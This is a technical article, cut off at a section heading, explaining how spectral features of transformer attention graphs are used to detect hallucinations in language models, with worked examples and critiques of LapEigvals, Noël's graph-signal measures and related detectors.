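# Laplacian eigenvalues of attention graphs as features for hallucination detection

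## Attention maps, graphs and hallucination detectors

The Laplacian eigenvalues of an attention graph are numbers that summarise how a language model distributed its attention over a text. Several detectors use them to estimate whether the model's answer is a hallucination, roughly a fluent and confident answer that is false. The model already computes attention weights as it answers, so these detectors need no search engine or repeated sampling. They do need access to the model's internals, so researchers develop them on models with downloadable weights.

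### How a model produces an attention map

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. Most current models are decoders, which predict the next token from the tokens so far, append it, and repeat. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much of every earlier token's information to mix into the current one.

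From the hidden states a head derives a query vector and a key vector for every token. Comparing the query of token *i* with the key of token *j* gives a score $s_{ij}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

Every weight is positive, and the division makes the weights that token *i* gives out sum to 1. The sum stops at *i* because of the causal mask. During training the model processes whole texts at once, so without the mask it could copy the next token from its input. The mask prevents this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity (Lee, 2025, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*), which softmax turns into weights of exactly 0.

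Take the three tokens "Who wrote Emma" and suppose that the scores of "Emma" against them are 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, their total is 11.11, and the weights come out at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. With made-up scores for the second row as well, the whole attention map is:

| | Who | wrote | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **wrote** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **Emma** | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

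Each row of an attention map holds the weights a token gives, and each column holds the weights a token receives. The diagonal holds the self-attention weights, which tokens give to themselves. Everything above the diagonal is 0, so the map is lower triangular. Because each row has a fixed sum, a head must assign the same total weight even when no token is relevant, and that weight often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

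The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024, *Lookback Lens*). Each head produces one map, so a question and answer totalling 200 tokens yield 1,024 maps with 20,100 non-zero weights each, or about 20 million numbers. Any detector has to condense these numbers.

### What counts as a hallucination

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) defines hallucinations broadly, as fluent and confident output that is incorrect, unverifiable or unsupported by the input. The labels in the experiments are usually narrower. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) introduced the LapEigvals detector in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. They put questions from six public datasets to three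 open models, then used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to compare each answer with one or more reference answers and mark it correct, incorrect or refused. They labelled the incorrect answers as hallucinations and discarded the refusals. One example in gpt-4o-mini's instructions asks for the young guitarist who played with Buddy Guy. The reference answers are Quinn Sullivan and Eric Gales, so "Ronnie Earl" is incorrect.

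The label therefore records whether one model judged an answer to disagree with a reference list. It does not distinguish an invented name from a confusion between two real ones. A lucky guess counts as correct, and the judging model's mistakes become errors in the data.

Chuang and colleagues study a different failure, which they call contextual hallucination. The prompt contains the correct facts, in an article to summarise or a passage to answer from, but the model still gets them wrong. A statement counts as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't support it, even if it is true, so an answer that repeats an error in the passage doesn't count. The labels again came from a model, GPT-4o, which marked the unsupported parts of each output. People also checked 70 of the summaries and agreed with GPT-4o 97% of the time.

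When a model answers from a supplied document, the relevant facts are among the input tokens, and an attention map shows directly how much weight they received. When the model is given only a question, the facts are in its parameters, if anywhere, and attention can reflect them only indirectly. Good results in detecting one kind of hallucination are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on the other.

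### Probes, training-free scores and AUROC

A detector can use attention maps through either a probe or a training-free score. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal quantities using labelled answers. Here it is usually logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability of hallucination. A training-free score needs no labels because it is a fixed formula that gives one number from one pass of the text through the model.

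Researchers evaluate both by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be higher for correct answers.

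AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, so it needs no threshold and does not change merely because one class is larger. This is useful because hallucinated answers outnumber correct ones in most of the datasets that Binkowski and colleagues built. But AUROC does not show how well a detector would work for a user at a particular threshold, and the first of the earlier detectors shows how much this leaves out.

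### The attention-based detectors of 2024

Two detectors from 2024 are the usual ancestors of the spectral methods, and they now serve mainly as baselines. AttentionScore, from Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, is training-free. It takes the logarithm of every self-attention weight in a layer and averages over the *T* tokens and *H* heads:

$$\text{AttentionScore} = \frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log a_{ii}^{(h)}$$

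On passages in which human annotators had marked errors, the score reached an AUROC of 0.72 at layer 21 of Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method. Computing it for all 32 layers took 0.22 seconds per passage. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of correct passages, it detected only 15% of the hallucinated ones. Performance also varied widely between layers. When Binkowski and colleagues applied the score across all layers to their question-answering data, its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.59, little better than chance. The two studies used different texts and used the layers differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the 0.72 can't be relied on elsewhere.

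Lookback Lens is a probe for contextual hallucination. For each head, and for each new token, Chuang and colleagues compute the average weight on the tokens of the supplied context and the average weight on the tokens generated so far, and form the lookback ratio:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

They average the ratio over a stretch of text to get one feature per head, then fit logistic regression. A low ratio means the model was attending mostly to its own earlier output. (The 2026 paper by Binkowski and colleagues prints the ratio with the response in the numerator, so high and low are reversed there.) A probe on these features, trained on question answering and tested on summaries, scored 0.853, against 0.836 for a probe on the hidden states of layer 28. Trained on summaries and tested on question answering, it scored 0.820 against 0.847. The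 two probes roughly tied, a respectable result given how much less the attention features contain. When the probes had to judge fixed windows of eight tokens, both transferred poorly, but the attention probe did better, at about 0.66 against 0.58.

Later methods build on this idea. *AggTruth* (2025) restricts the features to attention from new tokens to the supplied passage, and *LEMON* (2026) still uses the lookback features. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports a simpler pattern. In a comparison of ten correct and ten incorrect answers, certain heads gave more weight to the immediately preceding token when the answer was correct. Most heads showed no such difference, and averaging over a whole layer can hide it.

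Each of these features uses only the diagonal of the attention map, the entry next to it, or a block average. Treating the map as a graph allows features that depend on how the tokens connect.

### Graphs, Laplacians and eigenvalues

A weighted graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, each with a number called its weight. In an undirected graph, each edge has the same weight in both directions. The degree of a node is the sum of the weights on its edges. If the matrix *W* contains the weights and the diagonal matrix *D* contains the degrees, the standard Laplacian is $L = D - W$.

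Take four nodes in a row. Nodes 1 and 2 share an edge of weight 1, as do nodes 3 and 4, and a weak bridge of weight 0.1 connects 2 with 3. The degrees are 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1, and the Laplacian is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1.1 & -0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.1 & 1.1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvalue of *L* is a number $\lambda$ for which some non-zero vector *f* satisfies $Lf = \lambda f$: multiplying by the matrix only stretches *f*. To see what this has to do with connections, think of *f* as assigning a value to every node. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, gives the identity

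$$f^{\top} L f = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side adds up the disagreement across each edge, in proportion to the edge's weight. It cannot be negative, so neither can the eigenvalues. Giving every node the same value makes it 0, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second-smallest, the Fiedler value, measures the least disagreement possible once the values must differ (they have to average zero, with a fixed sum of squares). If a graph nearly falls into two parts, one can give the first part positive values and the second part negative ones, and pay only at the weak bridge. Changing the bridge in the example shows the effect:

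| Weight of the bridge | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.095, 2, 2.105 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |

When the bridge has weight 0.1, the eigenvector for the Fiedler value is about (1, 0.9, −0.9, −1), and the signs of its entries separate the two halves of the graph. Removing the bridge gives the Laplacian two zero eigenvalues, one for each separate piece.

A small Fiedler value thus signals a bottleneck. For the degree-normalized Laplacian, Cheeger's inequality states that $h^2/2 \le \lambda_2 \le 2h$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue. Here *h* is the number of connections cut divided by the total degree of the smaller side, minimized over all ways of splitting the graph in two. *FoSR* (2022) gives the example of two fully connected groups of *n* nodes joined by a single edge, for which *h* is $1/(1+n(n-1))$. With ten nodes in each group, *h* is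 1/91, so $\lambda_2$ is at most about 0.022. The eigenvalue does not locate the bottleneck, as *The Effectiveness of Curvature-Based Rewiring and the Role of Hyperparameters in GNNs* (2024) points out.

von Luxburg also warns that authors give the name "graph Laplacian" to different matrices. The warning applies with some force here. An attention graph is directed, since "Emma" gives weight to "Who" and gets none back, and the results above hold for undirected graphs. Even the treatment of self-attention depends on the definition: in the standard Laplacian, a node's weight to itself enters both its degree and *W*, and cancels.

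### The information-flow hypothesis

The reason to expect a connection to hallucination comes from graph neural networks, models in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, argued that these networks fail on long-distance tasks because information from exponentially many distant nodes has to fit into a fixed-size vector, a problem they called over-squashing. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, proposed measuring it by sensitivity, which is how much one node's final vector changes when another node's input changes. In a binary tree, the graph contributes a factor of only 1/162 to their bound on sensitivity for nodes five steps apart. They also connected over-squashing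 to Cheeger's inequality, since messages between two communities of nodes must all pass through the same few edges.

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to language models. They treated the attention map as a directed graph with probabilities on its edges, and bounded the last token's sensitivity to an earlier token by a sum over all paths between them through the layers, with each path weighted by the product of its attention weights. Early tokens have many such paths, while the last token has only one. In a motivating experiment, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the final digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, and at around 300 digits it began to answer "one". Their experiments tested copying and counting, but not whether a model gets facts wrong, such as who wrote a novel.

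Binkowski and colleagues hypothesize that hallucinations may accompany a disturbance of information flow caused by some form of bottleneck. This is a reasonable guess, but the reasoning behind it has weaknesses. Lee calls the second eigenvalue "a proxy within a proxy" for over-squashing, and notes that the theory built on effective resistance, a related measure of how well two nodes connect, excludes causal graphs. *Position* (2026) questions whether over-squashing matters in practice even for graph neural networks, because it found that reducing it did not consistently improve accuracy. Finally, LapEigvals uses the largest eigenvalues of a directed Laplacian, whereas the bottleneck results concern the second-smallest eigenvalue of an undirected one.

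Before building their detector, Binkowski and colleagues tested whether feature values in each head of Llama-3.1-8B differed between hallucinated and correct answers to trivia questions. The ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly in 91% of heads, and the logarithms of the self-attention weights in 80%. The comparison favors the eigenvalues because the test treated each of the ten as a separate example, which gave the Laplacian ten times as many data points. A larger sample makes a real difference of the same size look more significant. Even taken at face value, the result shows that attention differs between right and wrong answers, which is enough to build a detector on, but it doesn't identify a bottleneck as the reason.

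In a 2026 paper, Binkowski and colleagues restate the hypothesis more loosely, attributing hallucinations to a breakdown of internal flow and not only to a gap in knowledge. Their analysis focuses on attention sinks instead of bottlenecks. They caution that the association they observe does not establish direct causation, and that testing the mechanism will require experiments that intervene on the model.

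## Building a Laplacian from an attention map

To build a Laplacian from an attention map, one must decide whether to keep the direction of the edges, whether to treat the heads separately, how to scale the result, and which tokens to include. Published detectors differ on all four choices, so two papers may use the term "Laplacian eigenvalues" for unrelated quantities.

### Direction

LapEigvals keeps the directions. Binkowski and colleagues subtract the attention map *A* from a diagonal matrix of degrees, but in a directed graph "degree" could mean a row sum or a column sum. The row sums are useless here, because they are all 1. So they take the column sum, which is the attention a token receives, and divide it by the number of non-zero entries in the column:

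$$L = D - A, \qquad d_{ii} = \frac{\sum_{u} a_{ui}}{\#\{u : a_{ui} \neq 0\}}$$

They call this the out-degree because information flows out of the token that receives attention and into the token that gives it. The result is the directed attention Laplacian. It is a Laplacian only by analogy because its rows do not sum to 0, the identity about disagreement across edges does not hold, and its eigenvalues can be negative.

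The alternative is to average the map with its transpose and take the ordinary Laplacian of the undirected graph that results:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^{\top}), \qquad L = D - W, \qquad d_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}$$

Noël (2025) symmetrises the attention map in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Noël uses the same construction in *Geometry of Reason* (2026), on telling valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones, and in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), on faulty calls to external tools. The theory of undirected graphs applies in full to the symmetrised Laplacian, so no eigenvalue is negative and a small Fiedler value indicates a bottleneck.

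Symmetrising a decoder's attention map loses no information if the token order is known. Every weight between two different tokens runs from the later one to the earlier one, so doubling the entries of *W* below the diagonal recovers the original weights. Taking the eigenvalues does lose information, because they don't identify which token is which.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) uses a different graph, in which each token appears twice, once as a query that gives attention and once as a key that receives it. Edges run only between queries and keys. This graph is undirected by construction, and it also works for models in which one text attends to another.

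### Heads

LapEigvals builds one graph per head. Noël's papers pool the heads of a layer into a single graph, and so does Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, which introduces a detector called Free-Energy Signatures. Khazem takes a plain average. Noël weights each head by its total attention, but in ordinary attention each row sums to 1, so every head's total equals the number of tokens and the result is also a plain average. Noël's comparison of the two on Llama-3.1-8B still gives different best accuracies, 94.1% and 93.6%. The gap must come from something else in the computation, so differences of that size are not good evidence that one construction is better than another.

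Averaging heads into one graph can hide a bottleneck. Suppose that in one head token 2 gives nearly all its weight to token 1, and token 4 to token 3, while tokens 1 and 3 attend to themselves. The graph nearly splits into the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so its Fiedler value is near 0. In a second head, token 3 attends to token 1 and token 4 to token 2, which gives the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4} and again a Fiedler value near 0. The average of the two graphs is a ring through all four tokens, with a Fiedler value of about 0.5. In general, the Fiedler value of the averaged graph is never lower than the average of the heads' Fiedler values, and it can be much higher.

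One can also compute eigenvalues for each head and then summarise them across heads. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CHORD* when they adapted LapEigvals as a baseline for their own detector, which is meant to work on models it was not trained on. They take the mean and standard deviation over heads, so the number of features does not depend on how many heads a model has. Dahlem and colleagues also compute their quantities per head, then summarise them over all heads and layers.

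### Scaling

The largest eigenvalue of the plain symmetrised Laplacian grows with the length of the text, even when the pattern of attention stays the same. If 200 later tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.6, that token has 200 edges of weight 0.3. Its degree, excluding self-attention, is 60, so the largest eigenvalue is at least 60. With 400 later tokens, it would be at least 120.

The degree-normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, keeps all eigenvalues between 0 and 2. Deng and colleagues use it in their adaptation. Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) use it to compute the Fiedler value in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, which studies how models represent sequences of numbers, not hallucination. They normalise to compare graphs of different sizes. Noël and Khazem use the plain Laplacian. When Noël tried the alternatives on proofs,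 the best accuracy was 94.1% with the plain Laplacian, 93.4% with the normalised one and 93.0% with the random-walk version, $D^{-1}L$. The normalised and random-walk versions have the same eigenvalues and differ only in their eigenvectors.

After normalisation, the self-attention weights no longer cancel but stay in the degrees, so setting the diagonal of *W* to 0 beforehand changes the eigenvalues.

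The directed Laplacian in LapEigvals divides each column sum by its number of entries. For a text of *T* tokens, this keeps the trace of the degree matrix (the sum of its diagonal) between 1 and $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T$, which is about 5.9 for 200 tokens. Without the division, the trace would be exactly *T*. Dahlem and colleagues object that the trace grows with the length of the text, but the division removes most of that growth. Individual entries still depend on a token's position.

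### Tokens

Binkowski and colleagues use every token in the prompt and answer because, in earlier work on hidden states, picking the right token was hard and using the whole sequence worked better. Noël also passes the full text through the model and builds the graph on all of it. The adaptation by Deng and colleagues includes only selected tokens of the answer.

Deleting the prompt tokens from the directed Laplacian removes their eigenvalues and leaves the answer's eigenvalues unchanged. This is because a token receives attention only from itself and later tokens, and every token after an answer token is also part of the answer. In a symmetrised graph, the prompt tokens are neighbours of the answer tokens, so removing them can change every remaining eigenvalue.

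Bao and colleagues remove only the special start token that many models put before a text, then rescale each row to sum to 1 again. That token is often the largest attention sink, and rescaling can greatly increase the remaining weights. Rescaling also changes the directed eigenvalues, which deleting the token alone would not do.

### The published combinations

The methods also differ in which part of the spectrum they keep. LapEigvals keeps the *k* largest eigenvalues of each head. Noël keeps the Fiedler value, along with measures of how the hidden states vary over the graph. One of these is the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER), the share of hidden-state energy in eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Khazem computes functions of the whole spectrum. Deng and colleagues keep the smallest eigenvalues after the 0 that every undirected graph's Laplacian has.

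| Method | Edges | Graphs | Scaling | Tokens | Quantities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LapEigvals (Binkowski and colleagues) | Directed | One per head | Column sum divided by count | Prompt and answer | *k* largest eigenvalues |
| Noël | Symmetrised | One per layer | Plain | Whole text | Fiedler value, HFER and related measures |
| Free-Energy Signatures (Khazem) | Symmetrised | One per layer | Plain | Whole text | Functions of all eigenvalues |
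| LapEigvals as adapted by Deng and colleagues | Symmetrised | One per head, then mean and spread | Degree-normalised | Selected answer tokens | Smallest non-trivial eigenvalues |
| Dahlem and colleagues | Between queries and keys | One per head | Degree-normalised | Prompt and answer | Second singular value, bottleneck and asymmetry measures |
| Bao and colleagues | Symmetrised | One per layer | Degree-normalised for the Fiedler value | All but the start token | Fiedler value, HFER, spectral entropy |

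The original LapEigvals and the adaptation by Deng and colleagues share a name, but they differ in every column of the table except the one for graphs, where they partly agree. Confusion between them is fairly common. Khazem describes LapEigvals as taking a symmetrised Laplacian, and Dahlem and colleagues treat its features as functions of symmetrised spectra, but the published definition includes no symmetrisation. A "LapEigvals" score in another paper's comparison may therefore belong to a different feature, so the code is worth checking.

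### Eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian

Since *A* is lower triangular and *D* is diagonal, $L = D - A$ is lower triangular as well. The eigenvalues of any matrix are the values of $\lambda$ at which the determinant of $L - \lambda I$ is 0, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries:

$$\det(L - \lambda I) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} (l_{ii} - \lambda)$$

The product is 0 exactly when $\lambda$ equals one of the $l_{ii}$. The eigenvalues are thus the diagonal entries, and nobody has to solve anything to find them. When the model attends to all earlier tokens, column *i* has $T - i + 1$ non-zero entries, and

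$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui} \; - \; a_{ii}$$

This is the average attention that token *i* receives, minus its self-attention weight. The average includes the self-attention weight, which makes the sign hard to see. Writing $m_i$ for the average weight from strictly later tokens, for any token but the last, gives

$$\lambda_i = \frac{T-i}{T-i+1}\,(m_i - a_{ii})$$

An eigenvalue is positive when later tokens give token *i* more weight, on average, than it gives itself. Two tokens have constrained signs whatever the text:

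- The first token can attend only to itself, so $a_{11} = 1$. No average of attention weights exceeds 1, so its eigenvalue is never positive.
- The last token receives attention only from itself. Its average is its self-attention weight, and its eigenvalue is 0.

The largest eigenvalue in each head is therefore never below 0. The eigenvalues for tokens between the first and last can be positive or negative. For example, if the second and third rows of a map are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the second token receives 0.5 attention on average and has a self-attention weight of 0.3, so its eigenvalue is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

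The method depends on using column sums. With row sums, *D* would be the identity matrix and the eigenvalues would be $1 - a_{ii}$, which depend only on the self-attention weights. Some eigenvalues are negative because of the division. Without it, each eigenvalue would be the total attention from later tokens, which cannot be negative.

The published formulas contain two errors. The 2025 paper gives the weights above the diagonal as 1, but they should be 0. A 2026 paper by Binkowski and colleagues, which relates these eigenvalues to attention sinks, divides by $T - i$. That is correct if tokens are numbered from 0, but the paper numbers them from 1, so the divisor for the last token would be 0. The 2025 definition also requires counting non-zero entries, and low-precision arithmetic can round a tiny weight down to exactly 0, which lowers the count and inflates the average.

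### A three-token example

Take a head with the attention map

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns sum to 2.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and they have 3, 2 and 1 non-zero entries. Dividing each sum by its count gives degrees of 0.767, 0.2 and 0.3. Subtracting the diagonal of *A* then gives the directed eigenvalues −0.233, −0.1 and 0. LapEigvals with *k* = 2 would keep the largest two, 0 and −0.1, and drop −0.233, which belongs to the first token, even though that token receives by far the most attention in this head.

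For the symmetrised Laplacian, halve each weight below the diagonal to get the edges: 0.35 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.3 between 1 and 3, and 0.05 between 2 and 3. Then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.35 & -0.3 \\ -0.35 & 0.4 & -0.05 \\ -0.3 & -0.05 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the determinant of $L - \lambda I$ to 0 gives $\lambda(\lambda^2 - 1.4\lambda + 0.4125) = 0$. One root is 0, and the others are $0.7 \pm \tfrac12\sqrt{0.31}$, or 0.422 and 0.978. The eigenvalues must add up to the number of tokens minus the sum of the self-attention weights, here 3 − 1.6 = 1.4, which is a useful check on any implementation. The average eigenvalue of a plain symmetrised Laplacian therefore carries the same information as the average self-attention weight.

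The attention map is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 1, 0.3 and 0.3. Binkowski and colleagues use them in a comparison probe called AttnEigvals. The average logarithm of these eigenvalues is (0 − 1.204 − 1.204)/3 = −0.803. AttentionScore averages this quantity over heads, while the AttnLogDet probe uses each head's value as a separate feature.

| Matrix built from the same map | Eigenvalues |
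|---|---|
| Directed attention Laplacian | −0.233, −0.1, 0 |
| Directed, with row sums as degrees | 0, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Symmetrised, plain | 0, 0.422, 0.978 |
| Symmetrised, degree-normalised | 0, 0.626, 0.878 |
| Symmetrised, degree-normalised, diagonal removed first | 0, 1.133, 1.867 |
| Query–key graph, degree-normalised | 0, 0.528, 0.637, 1.363, 1.472, 2 |
| Attention map itself | 0.3, 0.3, 1 |

Bao and colleagues drop a start token and rescale the rows. Doing the same with the first token here leaves the rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and the plain Fiedler value falls from 0.422 to 0.25. Without the rescaling, it would fall to 0.1.

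The directed and symmetrised spectra omit different information about the attention map. Directed eigenvalues depend only on the column sums and the diagonal, so they do not show which later token attends to which earlier one. For example, suppose two four-token maps both begin with the rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). In the first map, the remaining rows are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), so token 3 attends mostly to token 1 and token 4 mostly to token 2. In the second, they are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), so tokens 3 and 4 each attend equally to tokens 1 and 2. Both maps have directed eigenvalues of −0.425, −0.067, −0.05 and 0, but the Fiedler value of the symmetrised Laplacian is 0.339 for the first map and 0.5 for the second.

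Symmetrised eigenvalues don't distinguish a token that many others attend to from a token that attends to many others. For example, in a map with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), tokens 2 and 3 both attend to token 1. In a map with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2. Both maps have symmetrised eigenvalues of 0, 0.320 and 0.680, but the first token's directed eigenvalue is −0.367 in the first map and −0.5 in the second.

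Dahlem and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Transposing their normalised map, which reverses every edge, does not change a score computed from the map's singular values or from the eigenvalues of its symmetric part. They list LapEigvals among the affected methods, which is correct for the symmetrised adaptation but not for the original. Transposing the example map and applying the published formula gives 0, 0.2 and 0.033 instead of −0.233, −0.1 and 0. The theorem also matters less for decoders, because the causal mask fixes the direction of every edge and no head can produce a transposed map. The kind of ambiguity shown by the previous pair of maps remains.

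### Computing cost

AttnEigvals and AttentionScore need only the diagonal of each map, which is 1,000 numbers for a text of 1,000 tokens. LapEigvals also needs the column sums, so it adds up about half a million weights per head and then sorts 1,000 results. This work grows with the square of the text's length, as does the size of the attention map.

A symmetrised Laplacian is not triangular, so finding its eigenvalues requires an eigendecomposition, which takes time that grows with the cube of the text's length in tokens. Noël measured 264 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens on an Nvidia A100 and 47.3 seconds for 10,000. At 264 milliseconds each, decomposing all 1,024 heads of a model the size of Llama-2-7B would take about four and a half minutes for one 1,000-token text. Pooling the heads into 32 layer graphs would cut this to about eight seconds.

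The computation can be fast for short texts. Khazem reports about 12 milliseconds per layer on one processor core for up to 512 tokens, and about 0.4 seconds per answer including the model's own pass over the text. Noël's 2025 paper reports 10 to 60 seconds for the same length on standard GPUs, so running time evidently depends heavily on the implementation.

For long texts, Noël uses the Lanczos method, which approximates a few extreme eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Computing 50 eigenvalues this way at 10,000 tokens took 773 milliseconds, 61 times faster than the 47.3 seconds measured for the full decomposition. Noël extrapolates that the full decomposition would take about 5 minutes at 32,000 tokens. This looks optimistic, since cubic growth would give about 26 minutes.

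The shortcut suits the Fiedler value, which is a single eigenvalue near the end of the spectrum, but not features that use much more of the spectrum. Noël's HFER sums energy over the upper half of the eigenvectors (5,000 of them at 10,000 tokens), and Free-Energy Signatures use every eigenvalue. The routine Noël timed also computes singular values of the attention matrix, not eigenvalues of the Laplacian, so the measured speed-up is a guide to computing time but doesn't test whether the shortcut produces the same features.

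## Scoring answers from the spectrum without training

Using a training-free score as a detector requires choosing a layer, a threshold and whether high or low values indicate a hallucination. Researchers usually use labelled answers to help make these choices, but they don't fit a classifier. Noël has done much of this work in three studies, which all use the same four statistics of the symmetrised Laplacian.

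### Fiedler value, HFER, smoothness and spectral entropy

The Fiedler value, $\lambda_2$, depends only on the attention map. HFER, smoothness and spectral entropy also depend on the hidden states, which a detector can collect in the same forward pass. These three metrics measure whether tokens that attend to each other have similar hidden states.

Let $u_1, \dots, u_N$ be the Laplacian's eigenvectors, ordered from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest, and let *X* hold one hidden state per row. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little across strong edges, and those with large eigenvalues change sharply. The share of the hidden states' energy (their total squared length) that lies along eigenvector *m* is

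$$p_m = \frac{\lVert u_m^{\top} X \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

and the three statistics are

$$\text{HFER} = \sum_{m > N/2} p_m, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

$$\text{smoothness} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(X^{\top} L X)}{\lambda_N \lVert X \rVert_F^2} = 1 - \sum_m p_m \frac{\lambda_m}{\lambda_N}$$

The trace in the smoothness formula is the Dirichlet energy, the total disagreement across edges summed over all coordinates of the hidden states.

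Take the earlier chain of four nodes, with strong edges between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4 and a bridge of weight 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, give each token a hidden state of a single number:

| | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 13, 11, 13, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fiedler value** | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| **HFER** | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| **Smoothness** | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| **Spectral entropy** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

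HFER is close to 0 when strongly connected tokens have equal values. When their values differ, HFER rises and smoothness falls. Spectral entropy is the same in both cases because it measures how evenly the energy is spread over the eigenvectors, regardless of which eigenvectors hold it.

The last column adds 10 to every value in the column before it. The differences between tokens stay the same, but HFER drops from 0.20 to 0.007 because nearly all the energy now lies along the constant eigenvector. Noël's formulas don't subtract the average hidden state first, so anything that enlarges the component common to all tokens lowers HFER, even if attention doesn't change.

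The formulas also imply limits that help check an implementation. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1. For a decoder, the Fiedler value of the plain symmetrised Laplacian cannot exceed $N/(2(N-1))$, which is 0.56 for ten tokens, because no later token attends to the last one and the edges joining it to the rest therefore have a total weight of at most ½. Noël's published averages break both limits. Smoothness runs from −0.144 to 1.012 in *Geometry of Reason*, and the 2025 paper reports final-layer Fiedler values of 0.76 to 0.78 for factual statements. These numbers can't have come from the formulas as printed, so a threshold copied from the papers may not suit a new implementation. The 2025 paper also defines a "smoothness index" that rises as the hidden states get rougher, the reverse of the later definition.

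### False statements

In the 2025 study, Noël ran GPT-2, the smaller DistilGPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 Medium on true statements and on false ones such as "Two plus two equals seven", with three runs per condition. The models only read these statements, so the experiment shows how a model processes a falsehood it is given, which may differ from what happens when it generates one.

Logical errors raised the final-layer HFER from between 0.12 and 0.14 to between 0.20 and 0.22. The standardised effects, 1.05 to 1.20, are conventionally large, but with only three runs in each group they could be due to chance. Errors that Noël classes as semantic left most statistics within the normal range. They raised the final-layer Fiedler value slightly in the GPT-2 family, for example from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2. In newer models the value fell, from 0.76 to 0.73 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B.

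Noël's detector flags a statement when its final-layer Fiedler value is unusually high, using a separate threshold for each subject domain. On 80 statements, 50 factual and 30 hallucinated, it was 88.75% accurate. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, reached 75%, and a baseline in the style of SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers, reached 65%. Labelling every statement factual would give 62.5%.

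Noël does not report recall (the share of hallucinations caught) or precision (the share of flagged items that really are hallucinations). An accuracy of 88.75% means nine errors, which could be nine missed hallucinations out of 30, nine false alarms, or a mix of the two. The detector's rule is also backwards for Qwen2.5-7B, where the semantic errors had much lower Fiedler values than the factual statements.

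### Valid and invalid proofs

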